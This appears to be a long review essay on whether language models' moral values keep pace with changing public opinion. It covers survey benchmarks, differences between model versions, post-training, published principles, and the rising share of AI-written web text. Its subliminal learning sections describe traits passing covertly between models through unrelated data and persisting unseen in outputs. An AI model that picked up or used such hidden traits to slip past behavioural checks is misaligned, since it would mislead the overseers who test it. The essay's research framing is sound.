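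Of the 36 countries, 14 had four surveys and 22 had three, so a survey picked at random would be the latest about 30% of the time. A random pick would be about 1.2 surveys out of date on average, if the lag counts each country's own surveys. Claude's answers were 0.97 surveys behind, but the margin of error reaches 1.25, so its lag can't be clearly distinguished from random guessing. Gemini's and Qwen's answers were about 0.7 surveys behind, which is clearly better than guessing.

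| Test | What the researchers compared | How the newest survey did | What chance would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Average over 75 questions in six or seven selected countries | Closest on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | One in three, with one comparison per model |
| Saha and colleagues | Each question in each country | Closest in 46–48% of cases | About 41% for Llama-3.3-70B |
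| Daryani and colleagues | Position of each country on a map of values | Closest in 36–57% of countries, depending on the model | About 30% |

The three results are compatible. Models' answers lean towards recent opinion, but only weakly for most models, and the lean looks strongest when researchers average over selected countries.

The lags also don't show when a model's values stopped changing. Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period. Compared with the latest survey, three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, but three of the four also placed them too far towards tradition. Claude and GPT-5.5, for instance, were ahead of the survey on self-expression and behind it on secular values. Some of the lead on self-expression may be real change since the last survey, which in many countries took place in 2017 or 2018. It may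 also come from post-training, or from the kinds of people who write online.

### How much change do the models predict?

A model could have learned how opinion changed and still give an outdated answer when the question does not mention a year. To test this, two of the research teams put the year in the prompt.

Saha and colleagues, for example, asked models to predict how people in France in 2010 and in 2020 would respond to the claim that "we worry too much about the future of the environment" and too little about prices and jobs. In the real surveys, agreement fell from 46.5% to 17.4% over the decade. A model that had learned how opinion changed should have predicted a similar drop.

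A model's paired predictions usually differed much less than opinion did. Among the pairs where opinion had changed at least moderately, both predictions were closer to the same survey year in 80–87% of cases, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to its own year in only 9–15% of these pairs, and the two predictions were identical in 10–56%. When a model's predictions did differ, they captured a smaller fraction of the larger changes. For changes of at least 0.20, the typical prediction captured only 26–40% of the real change.

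Daryani and colleagues found a similar shortfall. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models predicted 45–68% of the distance. They also tested whether the models' predictions captured the timing of the changes, by shuffling each model's predicted movements between periods. If a model had correctly placed most of a country's change between 2005 and 2012, for example, its predictions should fit worse after shuffling. Gemini's predictions fit worse, and Claude's fit slightly worse, but the difference was not significant for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. Most countries had only three surveys, which left few periods to shuffle. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT-5.5 also showed some sign of capturing the timing. Only Gemini did so in every version of the test.

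The models also predicted change that did not happen. When opinion in the surveys had barely changed, 30–36% of the paired predictions in *ChronoCulture* still differed noticeably. For questions with little or moderate change, using a model's undated answer for both years did better than using its dated answers. The models seem to have changed their answers because the year was different, without distinguishing the questions on which opinion had changed.

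Changes in the surveyed values sometimes reversed, and models predicted these reversals poorly. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries whose values had turned back sharply, including Japan, India and Jordan. Across 24 combinations of country and model, only seven predictions turned sharply at the right survey, and four of those covered at least half of the real distance. This matters because moral change can reverse, as the decline in American opposition to same-sex relations has done slightly since 2020. A model that has learned that societies become more liberal over time would make good predictions for most of the surveyed countries but miss the ones that turned back.

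Naming a year did help on questions with very large changes, where all six models in *ChronoCulture* predicted the older survey better when the prompt gave its year. The improvement was small, about 0.03 on the distance scale, and giving the newer year made almost no difference. The models' undated answers to these questions may already have been closer to the newer survey, so that naming a recent year added no information. Either way, a user can't reliably get a more current answer by putting the current year in the question. Daryani and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from naming the year of the latest survey, even though their models were on average several years behind it.

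Saha and colleagues found that, where opinion had changed strongly, models predicted the right direction in 94% of cases on family questions but only 45–52% on democracy, inequality and work, about as well as a coin toss. People have written a great deal about changes in family life, including same-sex marriage, which may explain the better results there. But heavy coverage does not guarantee a good prediction. Canadians' attitudes to abortion moved markedly between 1999 and 2022, yet Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar answers for both years.

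In the World Values Survey, accuracy also differed by region, mainly after opinion had changed. Where opinion was stable, models predicted both years accurately in 71–73% of cases in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Where it had changed strongly, they did so in 35% of cases in Western countries but only 16% in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. A model trained on newer text could therefore follow moral change in Canada and miss an equally large change in Egypt. The gap was much smaller in the International Social Survey Programme, so it may depend on which questions and countries a survey covers.

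Daryani and colleagues acknowledge a limit of these tests. A model that fails to give a historical answer when the prompt names a year may still contain the information, and another kind of prompt or further training might bring it out.

### Do successive versions express different values?

All three tests used released models after post-training and measured their predictions about populations, not their own stances. To find out whether those stances change, researchers need to ask successive versions the same questions.

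Even for predictions, comparing versions is difficult because newer models are usually better in other ways. Liu and colleagues' scores for German opinion rose from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for GPT-5. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, released as one family. The smallest scored 0.74 for Germany and the largest 0.85, a bigger gain than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. These models presumably learned from similar text, so a model can match recent surveys better simply by being larger.

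*ChronoCulture* provides a more direct check, because it records which survey year each model's answers most resembled when the prompt gave no date. Where opinion had changed moderately between two survey years, GPT-5.4 predicted both years accurately for 66% of pairs, against 56% for the older GPT-4o. But its undated answers were no more likely to be closest to the newest survey, at 45.9% of cases against 47.3% for GPT-4o. The surveys stopped in 2022, before either model came out, so this test can't detect whether GPT-5.4 had learned opinion from 2024 or 2025.

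Tests of what models value, as opposed to what they predict, often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which includes universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for those close to you), self-direction, achievement and power. *Value Portrait* (2025) scored several models on these values, including the September 2024 and January 2025 versions of Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. Between the two versions, universalism rose from 0.08 to 0.40, benevolence from −0.22 to 0.92 and self-direction from −0.38 to 0.60, while power and achievement fell.

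Public opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in four months. The newer version also came closer to the pattern most other models showed, so a change in Mistral's training methods is a more likely explanation than newer text. *Value Portrait* found only small differences between three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Scores for universalism, benevolence, self-direction and achievement all fell gradually, which the paper attributes to repeated tuning. If these versions had been following a society growing more concerned for others, universalism should have risen.

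Other comparisons mix a change of version with a change of model size or purpose. *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and compared Claude 3 Opus with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet on similar tasks. In creative writing, Opus strongly supported the user's values in 58.7% of cases, compared with about 40% or less for 3.7 Sonnet and a second comparison group. Opus also stressed authenticity, while the others stressed professionalism or helpfulness. The differences were smaller in software development. But Opus and Sonnet are separate lines of models, so this is weak evidence about how values change when a developer updates either line.

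*Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that values show trends across versions within a model family, which fits the GPT-4o result. It also reports that models can display different values depending on how a prompt describes them. A trend between versions could then partly reflect a change in how strongly the models respond to such prompts.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion on two releases of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The user presented as liberal or conservative, with fifty conversations for each political identity. Grok 3 answered in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The releases differed in which users they answered and in what they told them. Grok 4.3 no longer adapted its answers to suit liberal users, but still did so for conservative ones. Testing only neutral questions would have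 missed this change.

According to the audit, the data show a change in Grok's behaviour but not its cause. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved conversations with the earlier release. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer ask it new questions.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) distinguishes scoring a model's answers with a fixed key from comparing them with the answers of a real population. The Political Compass test, which places answers on political axes, uses a fixed key. A fixed key can show that a new version has become more liberal, but only a comparison with people can show whether the population moved the same way. The paper also points out that earlier research treated each survey question as independent. People's answers are correlated, so someone who thinks abortion is always wrong is more likely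 to be religious. A model could match the national figure on every question and still get these correlations wrong.

### Separating newer text from other changes

None of these comparisons between versions isolates the effect of newer text. A company may change the corpus, model size, ratings and written principles between releases, and outsiders see only the combined result. A cleaner experiment would be to train two models in the same way on corpora that differ only in their end date, then compare their answers before post-training. Saha and colleagues make a related proposal to train models on text from particular periods and teach them to predict how survey answers change.

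The experiment would need some questions on which opinion had changed between the two end dates and some on which it had not. If the newer model's answers moved only on the first kind, newer text would be the likely cause. If they moved equally on both, the difference would be ordinary variation between training runs. The end dates would also have to be several years apart. When each year contributes the same amount of text, as in the example at the start, adding one year moves the corpus average by only one point, and a model that followed that average would move just as little.

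Researchers would also need human answers from the later period. World Values Survey wave 8 had not appeared when Saha and colleagues wrote, so their benchmark stops in 2022 and has no survey data to compare with a model's answers about later years. Finally, the newer corpus would contain more text written by AI, so a later end date would change who wrote the text as well as when it was written.

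## After pretraining, do models learn from people or from earlier models?

Pretraining on newer text may teach a model newer views, but post-training largely determines which views it expresses by default. Developers shape that default with example answers, ratings by people, ratings by another model, and written principles. People can put their current moral judgement into any of these. An earlier model can also produce much of this material, and its contributions reflect its own training.

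### Who writes the answers and who judges them?

Post-training usually starts with the developer collecting requests, pairing each with an example answer, and adjusting the model to make those answers more probable. If the examples treat assisted dying as a matter on which reasonable people differ, the model learns to answer that way. People who write new examples bring in their current judgement, but models wrote the answers in many widely used collections of examples.

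In the next stage, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer can train the language model on these choices directly, or train a reward model to predict them and then train the language model to get high scores from it. Each choice is a new human judgement, but raters can only choose between the answers they are shown, which usually come from a model. For example, a rater who has just changed their mind about assisted dying can't express that if both answers are equally neutral.

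A model can also do the rating, which is cheaper and faster. The developer still picks the rating model and writes its instructions, but the ratings depend on what that model learned in its own training. If a developer keeps using a rating model from 2024, new versions will continue to learn from the outlook it had then.

Written principles let a few people influence a very large number of training examples. Anthropic describes having Claude write and rank examples based on its constitution. People supply the principles, and Claude works out how they apply in each case. If a principle is about fairness, Claude's existing idea of fairness probably affects the examples the next version learns from.

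| Material | What people decide | What an earlier model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Which examples to use, and the answers if people write them | The answers and sometimes the requests |
| Ratings by people | Which answer is better | Both answers |
| Ratings by a model | Which model judges, and its instructions | The answers and the verdicts |
| Written principles | The wording of the principles | Examples and verdicts that apply them |

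### When does a model acquire its stance?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) questioned models repeatedly during post-training to find out how much each step matters. The study started with four pretrained models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. The 550 questions came from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries and covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

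The researchers trained each model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that were both generated by a model. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model was 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and this shift was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. After training on Alpaca, the same model was hardly more neutral but 15 points more likely to answer in support of immigration. The training examples differed in the same way, as 72% of the WildChat material on the tested topics was neutral and 67% of the Alpaca material was supportive.

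Bhatia and colleagues think that WildChat is so neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. The experiment can't rule out that the people who chose to talk to GPT-3.5 also asked different kinds of questions. Still, models that other companies pretrained later most likely picked up GPT-3.5's reticence through ordinary imitation. This is one way old values could return without anyone intending it.

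The researchers then trained the models on preference pairs from two public collections, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three algorithms. They conclude that this step rarely changes the stance that the examples set, but their figures for UltraFeedback are more mixed. Support on abortion rose by only 5 to 11 points, depending on the algorithm, but support on climate change rose by 20 points with one algorithm and 27 with another, more than Alpaca had moved the smallest Llama model on immigration.

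They also found that the preferred and rejected answers in each pair mostly took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. To test pairs with clearer differences in position, they had a larger Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the data, one with the supportive answer preferred and the other with the opposing answer preferred.

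With these pairs, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the pairs without a reward model, made the smallest Llama model 53 points more likely to support immigration when the data favoured support. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which did not become its main stance. Proximal policy optimisation, which uses a reward model, changed the stance by no more than 2 points in either direction. This algorithm penalises the model for departing from what it learned from the examples, and the models' stances changed more when the researchers weakened that penalty.

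Raters whose morals have changed can change a model only if the pairs of answers they compare express different views and the training method lets the model's views shift. A developer who collects fresh ratings but reuses old example answers will probably keep much of the old stance. Old ratings cause a similar problem, since anyone who trains on HH-RLHF now is using judgements from 2022. Commercial developers use larger models and mix many kinds of data, and outsiders can't tell how closely their models follow the pattern in these experiments.

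### What happens to the views that training does not favour?

Models trained towards one side of a cultural disagreement gradually lose the ability to take the other side when asked. Dierking and colleagues found this loss when training on example answers and with two methods that train on preferences. The loss was greater after longer training and, with the preference methods, when the penalty for departing from the pretrained model was weaker.

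Some models stopped choosing the opposing option in multiple-choice questions when asked to, but could still argue for it in free text. Further training weakened that ability too. By the end of training on example answers, Llama-3.1 rarely chose the opposing option in multiple-choice questions when asked. Recognition training then raised its success rate above 90%.

Even if a model learned an emerging view from fresh text, post-training that opposes the view could therefore make it hard for people who hold it to get the model to argue their side. If the developer then used that model to write varied examples for its successor, the examples might be less varied than intended.

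Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer set a target for how often each perspective should appear. They show that the best compromise between the target and the ordinary reward has a simple form:

```
share of a perspective is proportional to
  (share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α
```

The number α ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values enforce the developer's target more strictly. Suppose a model after ordinary training gives an older view in 98% of answers and a newer one in 2%, and the target is 60% older and 40% newer. With α at 0.5, the newer view appears in about 10% of answers, and with α at 0.9, in about 32%. In two preliminary tests on a Llama model, a practical version of the method moved the mix of perspectives closer to the target.

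A developer could take the target proportions of answers from a recent survey, which would bring new public opinion into post-training without any example answers on the topic. Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose targets, and someone would still have to decide which questions deserve a mix of answers rather than a single one.

### Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

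A developer could read GPT-3.5's answers about immigration and see that they were neutral, but other traits may be harder to find. Developers often train a student model to imitate a teacher model's output, a process called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning.

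van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as an owl, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any badly formatted output and trained a copy of the same original model on 10,000 of the sequences. Another copy learned from numbers that the model had produced without the instruction. Finally, they asked both copies to name their favourite animal.

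The copies trained on the teacher's numbers named its favourite animal more often, though not for every animal. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for dogs, elephants and tigers fell. The effect was stronger when the teacher favoured a politician. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. But a model from the company Mistral showed almost no effect with any trait.

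None of these experiments tested a moral judgement, and liking one politician is a much simpler trait than holding a view on abortion. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments are still the better evidence on values.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes how a student model could pick up a preference from numbers its teacher produced. Telling a model that it loves owls has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, a vector, to its internal calculations. The vector changes what the model says about animals and, slightly, which numbers it produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference. This would work best if the student started from the same model as the teacher, since the same vector would then have the same effect in both.

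In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. They also measured how much more likely each of those students was to name the animal than its matched control was.

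| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between different models, but the effect is much weaker. Some of the strongest of these transfers also needed so much training that the student became worse at predicting text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models.

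It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, although their evidence comes from a very small model.

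In a newer form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. But the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, and much of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the training signal.

Filtering the data by subject may not be enough to stop a trait from passing between models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which traits were passed on even when the text had been faithfully paraphrased or contradicted them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer between different models when the requests cover a wide range of subjects. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal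 Signals in Preference Labels* that a biased model judge could pass on its preference through its ratings alone, though unevenly.

Most of the purposes OpenAI gives for its synthetic data have little to do with moral opinion, but the data could still transmit a model's moral views if traits can pass from one model to another through numbers. The risk is greatest when a developer repeats post-training on the same pretrained model and uses the previous version as the teacher. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a new model, so any hidden transfer from its predecessors was probably much weaker. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, from model collapse because an inherited trait need not make the student worse at anything.

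A trait would have to survive several generations of models to hold values in place for long. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three teacher models to prefer owls and followed each through ten generations. Each model wrote number sequences, and the researchers trained the next generation, a fresh copy of the original model, on the sequences that contained only digits and punctuation. The teachers mentioned owls in 100% of their answers to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

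After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average, so it would halve every six or seven generations. The trait may have lasted unusually long in these chains, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for producing many usable sequences. Every generation also started from the same pretrained model and learned only from its predecessor's output. In commercial training, other data would probably remove an accidental trait faster, unless the developer kept rewarding it.

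Models could also have the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. A developer who tested only the models' answers, under one set of instructions, could miss an inherited trait.

### Do published principles keep up with society?

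Post-training could also be the fastest way to update a model's values, because a developer can rewrite its principles without waiting for the corpus to change. In the earlier example with β at 50, ratings that slightly favoured the older view outweighed new text that favoured the newer one. If revised principles reversed those ratings, the same formula would give the newer view odds of more than 400 to one, with no further text.

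Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their principles and have revised them substantially. Anthropic's first constitution, published in May 2023, drew on sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (*Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*). The January 2026 edition replaced a list of principles with a long explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that it kept some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

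Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the new edition adds the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". The public has no settled view on whether an AI system can matter morally, so this addition came from Anthropic's own judgement, not from public opinion.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024. The most value-laden change in the 18 August 2026 edition concerns how models should behave in relationships with teenagers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe it as added clarity about which interactions are appropriate. OpenAI also revised how models should handle false premises and removed guidance that only older models needed. The Spec already contained principles for users under 18, so the new text looks more like a refinement than a change of moral view.

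The companies' reasons for revising are mostly practical. Anthropic replaced its first constitution partly because Claude had trouble applying the guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities as the usual reasons for an update. A shift in public morality could reach OpenAI through the feedback, but the people who send it are not a representative sample of society.

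OpenAI says that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models and that training may lag behind an update. It wants the document to stay open to revision without becoming "an unstable moving target". That is sensible, since a model that changed its morals with every news story would be hard to rely on, but it means that someone has to decide when a new view has lasted long enough to justify a revision.

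The main objection to relying on revised principles is that a few companies decide what the revisions say. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes Anthropic's constitution as aiming to instil the values that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can read it and comment, and OpenAI says that many revisions came from public feedback, but the company makes the final decision.

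OpenAI recognises part of the problem. It says that training models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. It therefore makes many of the Spec's rules defaults, which users can override. This protects people who know what they want and ask for it, but many others will probably accept the defaults. If post-training has been one-sided, a model may also be worse at following requests to change them.

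Millions of American adults changed their views of same-sex relationships without needing anyone's approval. A similar change today would reach a model's default answers through post-training only if the company's staff noticed it and chose to train for it. They might do so years before most people agreed, or still refuse long after most people had.

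## How much new text is written by AI, and what does training on it do to moral views?

Developers choose the examples and principles for post-training, but they collect much of a pretraining corpus from the open web, where anyone can publish what a model wrote. A new model could therefore learn an older model's values without any developer deciding to reuse them. The size of this effect depends on how much AI text the corpus contains and how the views in that text differ from those in human writing.

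### Counting AI text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl archives dated January 2019 to August 2026. They ran detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing, on each page. They counted a page as AI-generated if a model had written or edited its text. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters because detectors are unreliable on short text.

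Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the raw share of flagged pages is misleading. The simplest correction is:

```
true share =
  (share flagged − false alarm rate)
  ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)
```

On English pages, the main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of human-written pages and about 72.5% of fully AI-written test texts. If it flagged 25% of a new sample, the true AI-written share would be about 30%, or (25 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5).

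Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text. To check that the flagged pages were written by humans, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 pages from those crawls. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Their full statistical model extends the simple formula with a second detector for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page.

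An estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied widely by type of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites, such as WordPress and the European Union | 11.6% |
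| On the least central sites, such as small businesses and personal pages | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .edu and .gov addresses | about 6% |
| With 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| With fewer than 150 words | 15.2% |

A site is central here if many other well-linked sites link to it. The two least central groups of sites held about 70% of the pages and accounted for almost 79% of the growth since December 2021.

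The estimate depends on how the detectors' error rates are assumed to change over time. Fifteen versions of the statistical model gave between 22.3% and 24.2%, but all of them let the error rates change only once, after 2021. When the researchers let the false alarm rate vary from crawl to crawl in a smaller pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, and the share seemed to decline late in the period. More flags could mean more AI text, or that people now write in ways that set off the detector. It is hard to tell which, because no archive of recent web pages is known to be human-written. For the pilot's estimates to be right, human writing would have to have changed very quickly, which seems unlikely, but the recent speed-up in AI text is still less certain than the rise itself.

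### New pages and old pages

Other researchers measured newly published text or whole sites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used monthly samples of English pages that the Internet Archive had just saved for the first time. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and looked separately at pages dated after ChatGPT's release. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search marketing firm Graphite, covered only articles and averaged the results of three detectors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, using 15 pages from each.

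| Count | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles, early 2026 | about 50% |
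| He and Govindan | Sites made up mostly of AI-written prose, January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the old pages in every crawl, which make the AI share of a crawl smaller than that of recent writing. The figure for recent pages is also rough, because Bestvater and colleagues, in their study published by Pew Research Center, found dates on only 10–15% of pages, and those pages are not a random sample.

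The gap between Bestvater and colleagues' 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for English-only pages is harder to explain. Bestvater and colleagues included very short pages and did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without their minimum length, the same detector would flag 13–19% of English pages. That range is entirely above 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure, so part of the gap remains.

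Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth across all pages. Both can be right, because even if half of new articles are AI-written every year, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages accumulate. Accumulation alone would not make that growth speed up, though. That would take something else, perhaps growth in business and product pages, which Graphite did not count. Graphite's split between AI and human articles is also less clear than it sounds, because people and models now write many articles together, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions.

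### From a share of pages to a share of training data

The share of AI text in a model's training data from these crawls could differ from 24%. Longer pages contribute more words and are more likely to contain AI text. If long pages average 1,000 words, medium ones 220 and short ones 100, pages with AI text would hold about 28% of all the words. Some of those words would still be written by humans, because a page counts even if a model only edited it.

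Developers also filter pages before training. He and Govindan put 50 million crawled pages through similar steps, including a minimum length, a quality filter designed for language-model training data and the removal of duplicates. Only 20.7% survived. If fluent AI prose passes such filters more easily than human writing, filtering raises the AI share. For example, if 30% of AI pages but only 20% of human pages survived, a crawl with 24% AI pages would become a corpus with 32%.

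A developer who favours universities, governments and well-linked sites, or who keeps a lot of old text, would take in much less AI text. If text from after 2022 makes up a fifth of a corpus and a third of it is AI-written, AI text is only about 7% of the whole. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl. A developer who pays publishers for access could therefore add human text that none of these counts include.

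The effect on moral views depends on the AI share of passages that argue about right and wrong, which none of these studies measured. The least central sites include a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor, which probably publish little on abortion or immigration. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. Social media, where people often argue about morality, is largely missing from Common Crawl. The AI share of moral writing could therefore be well below 24%, though it may rise.

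### Why rare content goes first

Model collapse is the loss of quality and rare content when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model produces rare content less often, so each new generation trains on fewer examples of it and learns it less well.

Chance alone can remove a rare view from a model's output. Suppose a model writes 100 passages on some question and a view has a 2% chance of appearing in each. The view will be missing from all 100 about 13% of the time (0.98^100). A view with a 40% chance will almost never be missing. If the next model learned only from those 100 passages, it could not recover the missing view. Chance matters much less in a corpus of trillions of words, where even a view that one writer in fifty holds will usually appear many times.

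A more systematic loss comes from how models choose words. Developers often set a model's "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, the software raises the odds between any two options to the power of 1.25. If the options were two opposing views, a minority view at 40% would fall to 37.6%, and one at 2% would fall to about 0.8%. After three rounds in which each model learned only from the one before, they would be at about 31% and 0.05%.

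The results of model collapse experiments depend heavily on whether synthetic data replaces human data or is added to it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which each generation adds its own error to the errors it inherited. Nothing corrects those errors if each model learns only from its predecessor, but also training every generation on fresh human text helps correct them. The paper cites 2024 research in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse.

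The paper also finds that collapse comes faster when the errors are biased. Suppose 25 generations each make an error of one point. Random errors would partly cancel and typically add up to about five points, while errors in the same direction would add up to 25. A model that consistently understates a minority's view makes errors in the same direction, so a very large corpus, which reduces random error, will not help.

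Commercial developers keep human text in the corpus and add to it, so complete collapse is unlikely. The more realistic danger is that rare views remain in the corpus but appear less often than they do in human writing.

### Following one rare view through the loop

Suppose 2% of the passages that people write about pets argue that nobody should own one. Models state this view a quarter as often as their training text does, and AI writes a quarter of each new corpus. The view's share of the next corpus is then:

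```
next share =
  human fraction × share in human text
  + AI fraction × model's ratio × last share

= 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 0.25 × 2%
= 1.625%
```

The next model learns from a corpus in which the view has a 1.625% share, and its own output brings the following corpus to 1.602%. After that the share hardly moves, because human writers supply 1.5 points every time. It settles at:

```
settled share =
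  human fraction × share in human text
  ÷ (1 − AI fraction × model's ratio)

= 1.5% ÷ 0.9375
= 1.6%
```

The view loses a fifth of its share in the corpus, nearly all of it in the first round, but it doesn't vanish as long as people keep writing it. Users would notice a bigger loss because the model also understates the view. A model trained on purely human text would argue against pet ownership in 0.5% of its passages about pets, and one trained after the loop has settled would do so in 0.4%. The understatement therefore hides the view from users far more than the loop does.

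The result changes if AI writes more of the corpus or if models understate the view more severely.

| AI fraction of the corpus | Models state the view half as often | A quarter as often | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.71% | 1.60% | 1.50% |
| 50% | 1.33% | 1.14% | 1.00% |
| 90% | 0.36% | 0.26% | 0.20% |

When AI writes a quarter of the corpus, the view's share is still 1.5% even if the models never state it. A rising AI fraction has a larger effect because it shrinks the part that people write. If the AI share of web pages kept growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would reach half in late 2029, and the view's share would then be about 1.1% in a corpus that matched the web. This projection simply extends the current trend, and the plateau that Graphite found in new articles is a reason to doubt it.

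The ratio might also fall as the view becomes rarer. At a temperature of 0.8, a view with a 40% share of the training text appears about 0.94 times as often in the model's output as in that text. The ratio is 0.38 for a 2% view and 0.32 for a 1% view. The view's share would then settle lower than it would with a fixed ratio, but never below the last column of the table.

Models can also overstate a view. If they argued against pet ownership twice as often as their training text did, the view would settle at 3% of the corpus, above its share in human writing. In the earlier comparisons with surveys, three of four models similarly placed countries further towards self-expression values than the surveys did. Retraining on model output could therefore make some new moral views look more popular than they are. All of this assumes that people keep expressing the view in writing at the same rate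 whatever models tell them, which may not be true.

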